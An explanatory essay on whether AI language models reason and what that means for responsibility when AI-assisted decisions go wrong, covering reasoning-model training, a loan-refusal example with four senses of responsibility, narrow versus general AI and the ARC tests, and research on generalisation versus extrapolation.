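# Whether AI models reason, and what the answer means for responsibility when AI-assisted decisions go wrong

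## What is being asked when people ask whether AI reasons and who is responsible?

A language model is a neural network (a program governed by a very large set of adjustable numbers) trained to predict the next piece of a text. Assistants such as ChatGPT are built on language models, and organisations use models to help make decisions about matters such as medical treatment and credit. Since 2024 the leading models have written out what look like steps of reasoning before they answer. Some researchers think these steps are reasoning, while others think they only resemble it. The disagreement has spread to arguments about who is responsible when an AI-assisted decision (one that draws on a model's output, whether or not a person approves it) harms someone. In those cases, it can seem to matter a good deal whether the model reasoned or only produced plausible words.

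People who ask whether AI reasons may be asking about its results, the process that produces them, or whether it has inner experience. The word "responsible" also has at least four senses.

### How a language model produces text

*Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan, 2024) defines a large language model, in the strict sense, as a function that takes in a sequence of tokens and returns a probability for each token that might come next. A token is a word or part of a word. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (Williamson, 2026) splits "I've never tickled an echidna!" into ten tokens, including "tick", "led", "ech", "id" and "na". To write anything from a limerick to a legal opinion, the software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

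The probabilities cannot come from simple counting. In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon imitated English by opening a book at random, looking for a given word and copying down the word after it. This works for pairs of words but soon fails for longer sequences. When Williamson was writing, Google found no page containing "tickled an echidna", so counting would give a valid English phrase a probability of zero.

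A modern model instead computes its probabilities by turning each token into a long list of numbers, altering those lists in a series of layers, and converting the result into a prediction. The adjustable numbers that control this computation, called parameters, start out random, and training corrects them. The model's penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Suppose a model with a vocabulary of three tokens gives them probabilities of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.89. The penalty is about 0.12 if the third token came next and about 4.6 if the first did. Training shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the average penalty, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text.

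Williamson illustrates how training progresses with a small model trained on Shakespeare and prompted with "to be or not". After 200 adjustments, it continued with near-random letters. After 1,000, it produced real words and a speaker's name, Coriolanus, but little grammar. After 2,400, it produced "to be some of you shall know", a passable imitation of Shakespeare. Williamson compares a model trained the same way on much of the internet to a slightly lossy compression of that text, as likely to produce insults or lies as its sources are. Developers then train the model further to make it useful.

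People often draw a quick conclusion from this description. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Shanahan gave the example of a model that receives the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and continues with "Neil Armstrong". Shanahan wrote that, in an important sense, the model was asked which words were most likely to follow that sequence in a vast body of text, not who walked on the Moon.

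Williamson answers with a harder example, a page from a graduate textbook on algebraic geometry with one symbol covered up. The surrounding paragraph shows that the symbol must name a point, but not which one. A reader who knows some geometry and has seen the previous page can be almost certain which. Williamson concludes that very good prediction necessarily involves "some sort of understanding". The example shows that next-token prediction has no upper limit of difficulty, so saying that a model "only predicts the next token" does not limit what it may have to compute, but the example does not show how a given model fills in the symbol. Shanahan has since moved in the same direction, and regrets an earlier remark that many tasks "can be reduced to" next-token prediction. Shanahan now writes that "cast as" would have been better, because the first wording seemed to rule out calling such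 models intelligent.

### What changed in 2024

By 2022, researchers had noticed that a language model did better on simple logic and arithmetic if the prompt told it to work step by step. Reasoning models are trained to do this. OpenAI announced the first of them, o1, on 12 September 2024. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the company used reinforcement learning, in which a program makes attempts, receives a score for each, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for the strongest American school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems on average, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o.

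The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 experts, gives an example adapted from real responses. A riddle describes something dark in the morning light that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without written reasoning immediately answered "sugar cube" and then defended the answer line by line. A reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before correctly choosing the coffee bean. But one step in its written reasoning was faulty. The model wrote that the pencil and the candle "seem to fit well" because height and drowning play no real part in how people make or use them, which is a reason to think they fit badly.

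Mathematics and programming suit reinforcement learning because software can check the outcome. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as one reason why such training became central to the new models. In the simplest version, described in *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026), the reward is 1 if the final answer matches the known answer and 0 if it does not.

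In *DeepSeek-R1*, the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI (2025) described such a run. The model made 16 attempts at each question, and the procedure compared each attempt's reward with the group average. If 4 of the 16 are correct, subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct attempt a value of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes every part of the correct attempts more likely, including any poor steps. Another reward covered only the layout, and nobody graded the reasoning itself. During training, the model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its written reasoning grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens. The word "wait" suddenly became more common at points where the model went back over earlier work.

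According to *Native Reasoning Models* (2026), this kind of training reinforces any written reasoning that ends in a correct answer. The text is not necessarily there for readers' benefit. DeepSeek's first version mixed English and Chinese in a single passage. When the company added a reward for keeping to one language, performance fell slightly.

This training method is still in use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September with one of the company's strongest models, describes using reinforcement learning to train models to write out their reasoning, usually called a chain of thought, at length before answering. Users seldom see the full text. OpenAI has shown summaries since o1, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic also withhold the raw version.

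### Right answers, reasoning and consciousness

Models do get hard problems right, and this is the easiest thing to establish. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports a score of 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. In May 2026, another OpenAI reasoning model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in geometry.

Asking whether an AI model reasons means asking how it reaches its answers. The Quanta Magazine essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* roughly defines reasoning as reaching a sound conclusion through intermediate steps that follow logically from one another. Correct answers alone do not show that a model does this. In the essay, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell points to AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting protein shapes, which works extremely well using statistical associations that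 nobody can spell out. Subbarao Kambhampati, a specialist in AI planning, suspects that reasoning models do something similar, a kind of approximate retrieval from their training text that is closer to pattern matching than to reasoning. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI holds that they reason as a human would, but also that it is more productive to discuss what they can do.

The vocabulary gives an unearned advantage to the view that AI models reason. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned colleagues against "wishful mnemonics", names such as UNDERSTAND for code that may not understand anything. "Reasoning model" could be another, since the label refers to a training method, and someone still has to show that the method produces reasoning.

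Whether a model is conscious, meaning that it has experiences, is a separate question. Exam scores and valid proofs would not answer it, and researchers can study how a model reaches its answers without first deciding whether it feels anything. Consciousness comes into arguments about blame mainly because some philosophers hold that only a conscious being can be responsible.

### A refused loan, and four ways of being responsible

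Suppose a bank buys a language model from a vendor to assess loan applications. The model recommends refusing one applicant and writes "unstable income" as the reason. The bank officer in charge of the file follows the recommendation. The refusal is a mistake, because the applicant could have repaid the loan comfortably, but the applicant's pattern of work was rare in the data the vendor used to train the model.

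The model got this file wrong. It may have judged the risk from the dates and amounts of the payments, or the file may simply have resembled others in which those two words appeared. The officer cannot tell which from the words themselves. Longer written reasoning might not settle it, because such text is not always faithful, meaning that it does not always show what led the model to its answer.

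Who is responsible for the mistake depends on what "responsible" means. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four senses of the word.

| Sense | Meaning | Example from the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Being a cause of what happened | The model's recommendation was responsible for the refusal. |
| Role | Having the tasks or duties of a position | The officer is responsible for checking each file before deciding. |
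| Liability | Owing compensation or facing a penalty in law | The bank is responsible for the applicant's losses, if a court finds that it broke a legal duty. |
| Moral | Being a fitting target of praise or blame | A manager at the vendor who knew that the data held few such applicants, and kept quiet, is responsible for the harm. |

Causal responsibility is the least demanding kind, because it requires only being *a* cause. Things and events can be causes as well as people, so the sparse data in part of the training set was a cause of the refusal just as the officer's decision was. Porter and colleagues treat causation as necessary but not sufficient for both liability and moral responsibility. Saying that the model caused the refusal is therefore compatible with nearly any view about who should pay or apologise. Liability also doesn't always come with blame, because some laws make a producer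 pay for a defective product without proof of fault.

The scheme goes back to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who introduced the senses through a story about a drunken sea captain, as the chapter *Hart on Responsibility* recounts. Vincent (2011), in *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts*, distinguishes six senses. The table omits one of Hart's original four, capacity-responsibility, which is the possession of powers such as understanding, reasoning and self-control that make a person answerable. Porter and colleagues leave it out because they take it for granted in human beings, but nobody can take it for granted in a language model. Whether a model reasons therefore bears on whether it can be blamed, though Hart's list also includes understanding and self-control.

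### Two opposite inferences

A common view is that AI does not reason, so humans are responsible when AI-assisted decisions go wrong. People who hold the opposite view think AI does reason and therefore shares the blame.

Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, takes a position close to the first. Coeckelbergh argues that AI systems lack the preconditions of responsibility, so only humans can be held responsible for what the systems do. But the preconditions Coeckelbergh names are freedom and consciousness. Porter and colleagues also deny that AI systems can be morally responsible, because a system cannot choose not to act as it does. Neither argument would fail if language models were shown to reason. Kildeev (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning and the Crisis of Legal Liability*, does base the argument on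 reasoning. Kildeev argues that theories of legal responsibility presuppose a thinking subject, so relying on machines that merely simulate reasoning unsettles those theories. Kildeev therefore concludes that there is a crisis of liability if AI does not reason, whereas the first inference concludes that a human is responsible.

"The humans" is also vague. In the loan case they include the officer, the officer's managers, the people who bought the model and the people who built it. Porter and colleagues describe how blame tends to fall on whoever was nearest to the outcome, even if that person had little chance to do better, an effect called the "moral crumple zone". It may also be that none of these people knew or controlled enough to deserve blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, in which someone seems to deserve blame for a harm but no one meets the conditions for it.

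The second inference is appealing out of long habit. The online essay *Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?* (2026) points out that before language models, anything that could speak and reason could also be held to account for what it said, so nobody had reason to check whether one ability could exist without the other. The essay accepts that models reason but doubts that responsibility follows. According to a reply, models lack what responsibility requires because they cannot make amends or bear a penalty, and do not persist as one coherent thing.

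If the officer had written "unstable income" unaided, the applicant could have demanded that the officer defend those words, and the officer could have stood by them or apologised. It is unclear what it would mean to demand the same of the model. The bank and the vendor would also lose nothing if the model were blamed. Porter and colleagues are wary of any talk of transferring responsibility to a machine because people and companies can use such talk to play down their own responsibility.

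## What separates a narrow system from a general one?

Developers build and test a narrow system for one task or a small family of tasks. In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the best player in the world, by searching through sequences of moves and replies, but it could not have played poker or priced a loan. AlphaFold predicts only the shapes of proteins. An ordinary credit scorer uses some facts about an applicant to estimate the chance of repayment.

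The language model in the loan example could do the credit scorer's job, and it could also translate the applicant's letter or write a program. A general system can do many kinds of task, including some that its developers did not build it for. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (Afridi, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) traces how OpenAI's models came to fit that description. GPT-3 could translate or answer questions if the user's prompt showed it the pattern to follow. Later models accept plain instructions, take in images and sound, and use other software. Developers also build agents, which are language models with added software that lets them use tools and work through many steps with little supervision.

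### How many tasks, and how well

A system can be mediocre at many tasks or excellent at only a few, so *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates systems on a grid of generality and performance, called Levels of AGI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that is at least as capable as a human at most tasks. Generality is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given standard. Performance, above the lowest level, is measured against adults who have the relevant skill. For example, a system's English prose is compared only with that of people fluent in English.

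| Performance | Standard | Narrow example |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue |
| Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold |

A general system's rating is the level it reaches on most tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its rivals "Emerging" because they wrote short essays competently but were weak at most other tasks, including mathematics. Leading models are no longer weak at mathematics, as the solution of the unit distance problem shows, but success in one subject is not enough to raise their rating.

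The grid has five levels of performance but only two of generality, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to this. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), they proposed five levels of generality instead, based on the number and variety of tasks a system masters. Their version fits the loan case better. A credit scorer that also detects fraud is slightly less narrow than one that doesn't, and a model that can handle any document in a bank is broader still, though it may play chess badly.

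### Skill that developers can buy

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that skill is the wrong thing to measure, even across many tasks, because developers can raise it by building their own knowledge of a task into the program or by supplying enormous amounts of training data.

Chollet uses a lookup table to show how a system can gain skill from data without becoming more general. The program stores many situations from a video game, each paired with a good move. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and makes the paired move. With enough stored situations, it could beat any human at the game, yet it would cope with anything unfamiliar no better than when it held a hundred entries. OpenAI Five, a system for the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. But it could play only a restricted version with 16 of the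 game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players below champion level had found ways to beat it reliably.

Chess skill is good evidence of intelligence in a person because nobody is born able to play. A strong player must have learned the game with general abilities that would also have been useful for many other things. Deep Blue did not learn chess that way, so its skill is mainly evidence of its engineers' intelligence.

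Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills across a range of tasks, given what it started with, how much practice it had and how unfamiliar the tasks were. If two systems start with the same built-in knowledge and get the same practice at tasks new to both, the one that ends up more skilled counts as more intelligent.

Chollet also grades how far a system's ability carries over to new situations. A noughts-and-crosses program that works through every possible position does not generalise at all, because nothing in the game can be new to it. A system with local generalisation can handle new cases of a known task after training on many examples of it, as when an image classifier sorts unseen photographs of cats and dogs. Broad generalisation covers a category of related tasks, including situations the developers could not have foreseen. A robot that could walk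 into a stranger's kitchen and make coffee would have it. Extreme generalisation extends to entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. In 2019 Chollet wrote that only humans, and possibly other intelligent species, had it.

The credit scorer generalises locally at best. It needs many past loans similar to the one it is scoring, and it had few for the applicant with the unusual work pattern.

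*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) also holds that speed of learning is what matters, but it rejects human ability as the standard because human intelligence is a collection of specialised skills. Chollet agrees that human skills are specialised. People are good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points, for example, but surprisingly bad at finding the longest. He still uses human ability as the standard, because every test needs some range of tasks and the human range is the only one that people can meaningfully assess.

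### The ARC tests

Chollet's paper introduced a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and in every pair the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be to complete a symmetrical pattern, or to keep the shape that appears most often. The test-taker must then apply the rule to a new grid and draw the result exactly. The puzzles need no language or schooling, only ideas such as object, number and symmetry that people have from very early in life. Some of the puzzles stay secret so neither the system nor its developers can prepare for them.

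In 2019 no machine-learning method seemed able to approach ARC. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), systems later beat the first version by using more computing power, and a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed. The best entry in the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 contest scored 24%. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 contest with 91.25% and that four teams passed 85%. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* lists the computing budget for contest entries as $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each.

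ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small games that come without instructions. The player has to experiment to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Scores depend heavily on the software around the model. In the standard set-up, a model keeps only the notes it writes for itself from one move to the next, while a "provider adapter" also preserves its reasoning.

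| Model | Standard set-up | With provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7%, for about $26,000 | 99.9%, for about $19,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | No score reported |

More reasoning often made the test cheaper to run. In the standard set-up, GPT-6 Astra's cost fell from $48,090 at medium effort to $26,098 at maximum effort because it finished the games in fewer moves. Cost matters on Chollet's view because an efficient learner should not need vast resources. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that ARC systems with similar accuracy could differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency. But the cost of a test run excludes earlier training, which Chollet's definition also counts.

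The contest entries show how much the surrounding software can contribute. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 &amp; 3 Agents*, describes agents that play an ARC-AGI-3 game in short bursts of moves to test guesses about its rules. They save confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files to consult later. The system scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard without training on the test games. Frieder attributes the result to many design choices together rather than to any single component.

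*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that ARC may measure skill at one class of puzzle. A result that Faisal mentions gives this some support. A model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, over two thousand times as many, and a model so much smaller is unlikely to be general in any other respect.

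Another doubt is whether models reach their answers by the intended rules. Quanta Magazine reports that research at the Santa Fe Institute involving Melanie Mitchell found that reasoning models could do very well on a collection of analogy-like visual puzzles by using "surface-level 'shortcuts'". Suppose the intended rule of a puzzle is "keep the largest shape", and the largest shape in every example is blue. A system that follows "keep the blue shape" will be right until the largest shape is red. The score can't show which rule the system used unless the test includes a case where the two rules give different answers. Chollet warned in 2019 that ARC might have such weaknesses.

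The Santa Fe work predates the strongest current models. A shortcut of this kind would also be harder to sustain through a whole ARC-AGI-3 game, because a wrong rule soon leads to a failed move. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra wrote out the games' mechanics as logical rules and planned with them. If the written rules actually guided its moves, this is better evidence of a general method than a correct grid would be.

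### Expert at one task, poor at an easier one

Some apparent unevenness in a model's abilities comes from how people run the test. By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics, but scored poorly on the ARC-AGI-3 games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced much of the gap to the test set-up. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once the software preserved its reasoning between moves and condensed long histories.

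Researchers describe AI models' abilities as a "jagged frontier" because models outperform people on some difficult tasks and fail at others that people find easy. Afridi and colleagues list uneven behaviour across subjects among the limitations that persisted from GPT-3 to GPT-5. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, observes that this pattern makes people wonder both how a model could succeed at the hard task without real understanding and how it could fail at the easy one if it had any. Freeborn argues that the understanding can be real but fractured, made up of many pieces that each work in a limited range of cases, rather than a few principles that apply everywhere. Freeborn develops this account for neural networks in general and leaves language models for separate treatment, but it would explain why language models' successes don't reliably predict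 where they will fail.

One success is a better guide to a person's other abilities than to an AI model's. People's scores on different intelligence tests correlate, so someone who does well on one will probably do well on the next. GPT-4 scored in the top tenth on a simulated bar exam. A bank that hired a person with that score could reasonably expect them to summarize a loan agreement faithfully. It would have had weaker grounds to expect this of GPT-4, which OpenAI described as prone to hallucination, or presenting false statements as fact.

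### Narrow systems that reason, and broad ones that might not

Generality and reasoning are different properties. A simple theorem prover is a program that derives conclusions from premises by fixed logical rules. Given the premises "every loan above $50,000 needs a guarantor" and "this loan is above $50,000", both in formal notation, it derives that this loan needs a guarantor. Every step is valid because its rules allow only valid steps. The prover reasons, if reasoning roughly means reaching sound conclusions through steps that follow from one another. But it is extremely narrow and could not, for example, read a letter from the loan applicant.

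A system could also be broad without reasoning. Chollet's lookup table could hold entries for a thousand games, or for exam questions in every school subject, and still only find the nearest stored case. Kambhampati suggests that reasoning models work by approximate retrieval, which would be a more sophisticated version of the same process. The Levels of AGI grid would not show whether a system works this way, because Morris and colleagues deliberately rate what systems can do and leave aside how they do it.

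Success across varied tasks is still some evidence of generality, because the more varied the tasks, the less plausible it is that a system has a stored answer for each. Success on tasks that are new to both the system and its developers is stronger evidence than success on familiar ones. High scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games rule out simple recall of solutions, but the system could still be relying on a collection of familiar tricks that may work on many tasks and may fail without warning on the next.

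### What a buyer can test

Chollet accepts testing a single skill when that skill is all the user wants. The credit scorer's stated task is to predict repayment, so the bank can run it on past loans with known outcomes and count the errors. How useful the test is depends on which loans are in the sample. A scorer could do well on average and still misjudge most applicants with irregular work, which the bank would discover only by counting that group's errors separately.

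No comparable test exists for a general system as a whole. Morris and colleagues point out that nobody can list every task such a system might perform, and they leave open what share of tasks it should have to pass. They suggest a test that people keep adding new tasks to. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) finds that existing tests still miss much of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with human performance. Showing that a system is not general is much easier, because it only takes some ordinary tasks that people can do and the system can't.

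A bank can avoid part of this problem by using a general model for one narrow purpose and testing it for that, as it would test the credit scorer. The bank should also record the intended purpose because some legal duties depend on it. The test has to cover the version the officers will use, including its instructions and the software around it, because a change in the software alone moved Gemini 4 Argon's result from 49.8% to 97.5%. The test also stops being informative once an officer asks the model to do something else, such as judge whether an applicant's explanation is honest. A general model will usually answer such a request, which a narrow credit scorer could not do.

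## How does generalisation differ from extrapolation?

Generalisation is success on new cases, usually of a familiar kind. Testing a credit scorer on past loans measures this. Extrapolation is prediction for cases outside the range or kind of the training data. The difference matters to the argument about reasoning because a person who has grasped a rule can apply it to cases quite unlike the ones they learned it from, and sceptics doubt that language models can do the same.

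### What a good test score promises

Statisticians imagine that cases come from a distribution, which gives every possible case a probability. Let f(x) be the system's answer to case x, y the right answer, and ℓ the penalty for getting it wrong. The expected error is the average penalty over an endless supply of cases from the distribution D:

R = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼D [ℓ(f(x), y)]

A system generalises if R is low for the distribution its training data came from. Nobody can compute R directly, so developers estimate it from a sample of cases they held back from training.

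They have to hold those cases back because success on the training data proves little. Freeborn recounts an experiment in which neural networks with millions of parameters learned randomly assigned labels perfectly. The labels had no pattern to find, so the networks must have memorised them. Yet networks of the same design generalised well when the labels were real.

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, give a formula that shows how much a test score is worth. For an error rate measured on n held-back cases, it says that with probability at least 1 − δ:

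error in use ≤ error on the test + 2Δ + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Here Δ measures how much the cases in use differ from the test cases. It is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same group of cases.

Suppose the credit scorer gets 50 of 1,000 held-back loans wrong, an error rate of 5%. With δ at 0.05, the last term is about 4 percentage points. If new applicants resemble the old ones, the bank can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 9%. But if people with irregular work made up 1% of the past loans and make up 20% of this year's applicants, Δ is at least 0.19. The upper limit then rises from 9% to at least 47%, so the test no longer guarantees that the scorer will do well, though it still may.

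Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system was trained on and the cases it is used on. A hospital faces this problem when it buys a model trained on another hospital's patients.

### Three ways to fit the same numbers

A simple example is the rule y = x with four training examples, at x = 2, 4, 8 and 12. A lookup table like Chollet's returns the nearest stored entry for any new input. A flexible curve can also pass through all four points. For example, y = x + 0.001(x − 2)(x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 12) does so because the added part is zero at each of them.

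| Input | Lookup table | Flexible curve | y = x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8 | 7.075 | 7 |
| 15 | 12 | 18.003 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 12 | about 974 million | 1,000 |

All three methods get every training example right. At 7, which lies between two examples, the curve is nearly right. This is interpolation, which a smooth curve usually does well because it has little room to deviate between neighbouring points. At 1,000 the curve is useless. Both the curve and the line y = x fit the four examples, so preferring the line requires another reason, such as its simplicity.

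Real networks behave in a similar way. *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units* (2018) describes small networks trained to reproduce numbers between −5 and 5 and tested on numbers between −20 and 20. The error, averaged over 100 trained networks for each design, rose steeply on both sides of the training range, even though many of the designs could in principle have represented y = x exactly.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus used the same rule to argue against relying on neural networks alone. His *Deep Learning* (2018) describes experiments from 1997 in which three-layer networks had to copy numbers written as binary digits. After training on even numbers such as 2, 4, 8 and 12, a network also copied some new even numbers, such as 6 and 14. It failed on every odd number, turning 15 into 14, for example. Adding units or layers did not help.

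The error makes sense in binary, where 15 is 1111 and 14 is 1110. The network was trained only on even numbers, which all end in 0, so it had no examples with 1 as the last digit. According to *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021), people usually copy the odd numbers without difficulty because the idea of copying is obvious to them.

Whether 7 is "outside the data" depends on how the system represents it. On the number line, 7 sits between 4 and 8. In binary it is 0111, and no number in the training set ends in 1. *Extrapolation in NLP* (2018) shows that the design of the system can remove the problem. A single-layer network failed on the odd numbers, but a version that first converted the digits into a single number and then fitted a straight line could handle numbers of any size. Marcus accepts in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020) that success depends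 heavily on such choices. The objection is that somebody had to choose the representation with the answer in mind.

### Why almost every new case is outside the hull

On a number line, it is obvious whether a new case falls inside or outside the range of the data. For cases described by many numbers, mathematicians use the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the data points. For points on a page, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. The hull consists of every weighted average of the points. Predicting a new case inside the hull is interpolation, and predicting one outside it is extrapolation.

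A loan file that lists only income and years in the current job can be plotted as a point on a page. An applicant whose income and years in the job are each ordinary for the data set can still fall outside the rubber band around the data points. This can happen to a high earner who has just started a job, if the data set has few such people. Each further fact in the file gives the applicant another way to fall outside it.

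Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that with more than about 100 dimensions, new cases almost never fall inside the convex hull of the training examples. They cite a result for points scattered evenly through a ball in d dimensions: a new point will almost certainly lie outside the hull unless there are more than 2^(d/2)/d examples. For d = 100, that is about 1.1 × 10¹³ examples. A small colour photograph has thousands of dimensions, because each pixel contributes three numbers.

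The true requirement is far higher. The threshold comes from a theorem in *On the shape of the convex hull of random points* (Bárány and Füredi, 1988) about the number of points at which some point in the set first falls inside the hull of the others. A typical new point falls inside only if the hull fills most of the ball. *Random Volumes in d-dimensional Polytopes* (Frieze, Pegden and Tkocz, 2020) reports a proof that this takes roughly d^(d/2) points, or 10¹⁰⁰ for d = 100. The correction strengthens the case that new points lie outside the hull.

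Balestriero and colleagues also tested real images, because these are not scattered evenly through a ball. They used a network already trained on photographs to turn each image into 512 numbers, then picked 10, 20 or 30 of those numbers at random. The table gives the share of test images that fell inside the hull of the training images.

| Images | 10 numbers | 20 numbers | 30 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
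| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR (small photographs) | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 90% | 26% | 1% |

Even with a million training photographs from ImageNet, 30 of the 512 numbers were enough to put nearly every test photograph outside the hull. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that working models are almost always extrapolating and, since these models are often very accurate, that being outside the hull is no sign that a model will fail.

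*Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (Cen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines extrapolation as reliable prediction for token sequences that do not occur in the training text. By that standard, nearly every long prompt requires extrapolation, just as "tickled an echidna" did for Google. Both definitions make extrapolation so common that sceptics must mean something else when they say neural networks can't do it.

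### Points between points on a curve

Sceptics can reply that the hull is the wrong boundary. Photographs of a head turning from left to right each contain thousands of numbers, but one number, the head's angle, accounts for most of the change between them. A weighted average of the left-facing and right-facing photographs is a blurred double image, not a face looking forward, so the forward-facing photograph can lie outside the hull of the other two even though it is halfway between them in the turn.

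Many researchers accept the manifold hypothesis, which says that natural data, such as images or sentences, generally lies on a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Chollet argues that a network learns to unfold this surface and then interpolates along it.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, tested the idea on networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs. Their last hidden layer, just before the output, produces 128 numbers for each image. Bonnasse-Gahot trained a second network to compress these into fewer numbers and then rebuild the original 128. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough for the original network to classify the rebuilt versions as accurately as before. In this compressed space, the great majority of test images fell inside the hull of the training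 images, and the more accurate networks needed fewer dimensions.

Bonnasse-Gahot also found that the hull was a poor guide to accuracy even there. A new case can be inside it and still be far from every training example. Distance from the nearest examples was a better guide, since networks were more likely to classify an image correctly if it was close to some training examples. This is how a system that interpolates should behave. But the experiments used small image classifiers, and it is much less clear what surface a language model would be interpolating on when it writes a proof.

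Freeborn thinks both sides are probably right. Most neural network predictions are outside the hull of the raw data and also close to interpolation on the curved surface. The important failures happen in cases that are off the surface altogether, and Freeborn expects networks to handle those cases poorly.

Freeborn argues that neural networks have a real but fractured understanding. On this view, a system understands something only if it has compressed the data into a model that captures real regularities. A lookup table for y = x needs another entry for every number, whereas the rule stays the same length however many numbers it covers. Many networks fall between a lookup table and a rule. A common type divides its possible inputs into many regions and applies a separate linear formula in each. Together, these formulas can closely fit a complicated pattern where there is data, but the outermost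 ones need not follow the pattern beyond it.

On Freeborn's account, asking whether a system interpolates or extrapolates is a stand-in for asking whether it has learned the right regularities. But answering the first question does not always answer the second. The curve in the example above is almost right at 7 even though its formula is wrong.

### Moving the test away from the training data

Outsiders rarely know what data a commercial language model was trained on, so they can't tell how new a question is to it. Researchers avoid this problem by training models on artificial data that they control completely.

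Zhao and colleagues used puzzles made of letters. One operation moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPL becomes NCCY. Another moves the first letter to the end, so APPL becomes PPLA. Each training puzzle asked for two operations in a row, and the model had to write the intermediate string before its answer. The researchers then changed one thing at a time.

| Change from the training puzzles | Steps and answer both correct |
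|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Familiar operations in a new combination | 0.01% |
| Operations absent from training | 0% |
| Three or five letters instead of four | 0% |

The errors followed the training data closely. One model returned four letters when given a five-letter string. Some models were trained on every combination except moving the first letter twice. On that puzzle, they always wrote the correct first step but almost always gave a wrong answer. Other models were trained on the two operations in only one order. When given the reverse order, they always wrote the wrong intermediate step but still gave the right answer, because both orders produce the same result.

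The models trained from scratch ranged from 62,000 to 3 billion parameters, and all showed the same pattern. Zhao and colleagues also further trained two existing language models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, with about 8 and 14 billion parameters, on the puzzles. The two models scored 8.52% and 0.01% on new combinations. Disturbing 5% of the prompt by inserting, deleting or replacing tokens cut their scores from 100% to 32% and 10%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that written reasoning is a "brittle mirage" that reproduces patterns from training.

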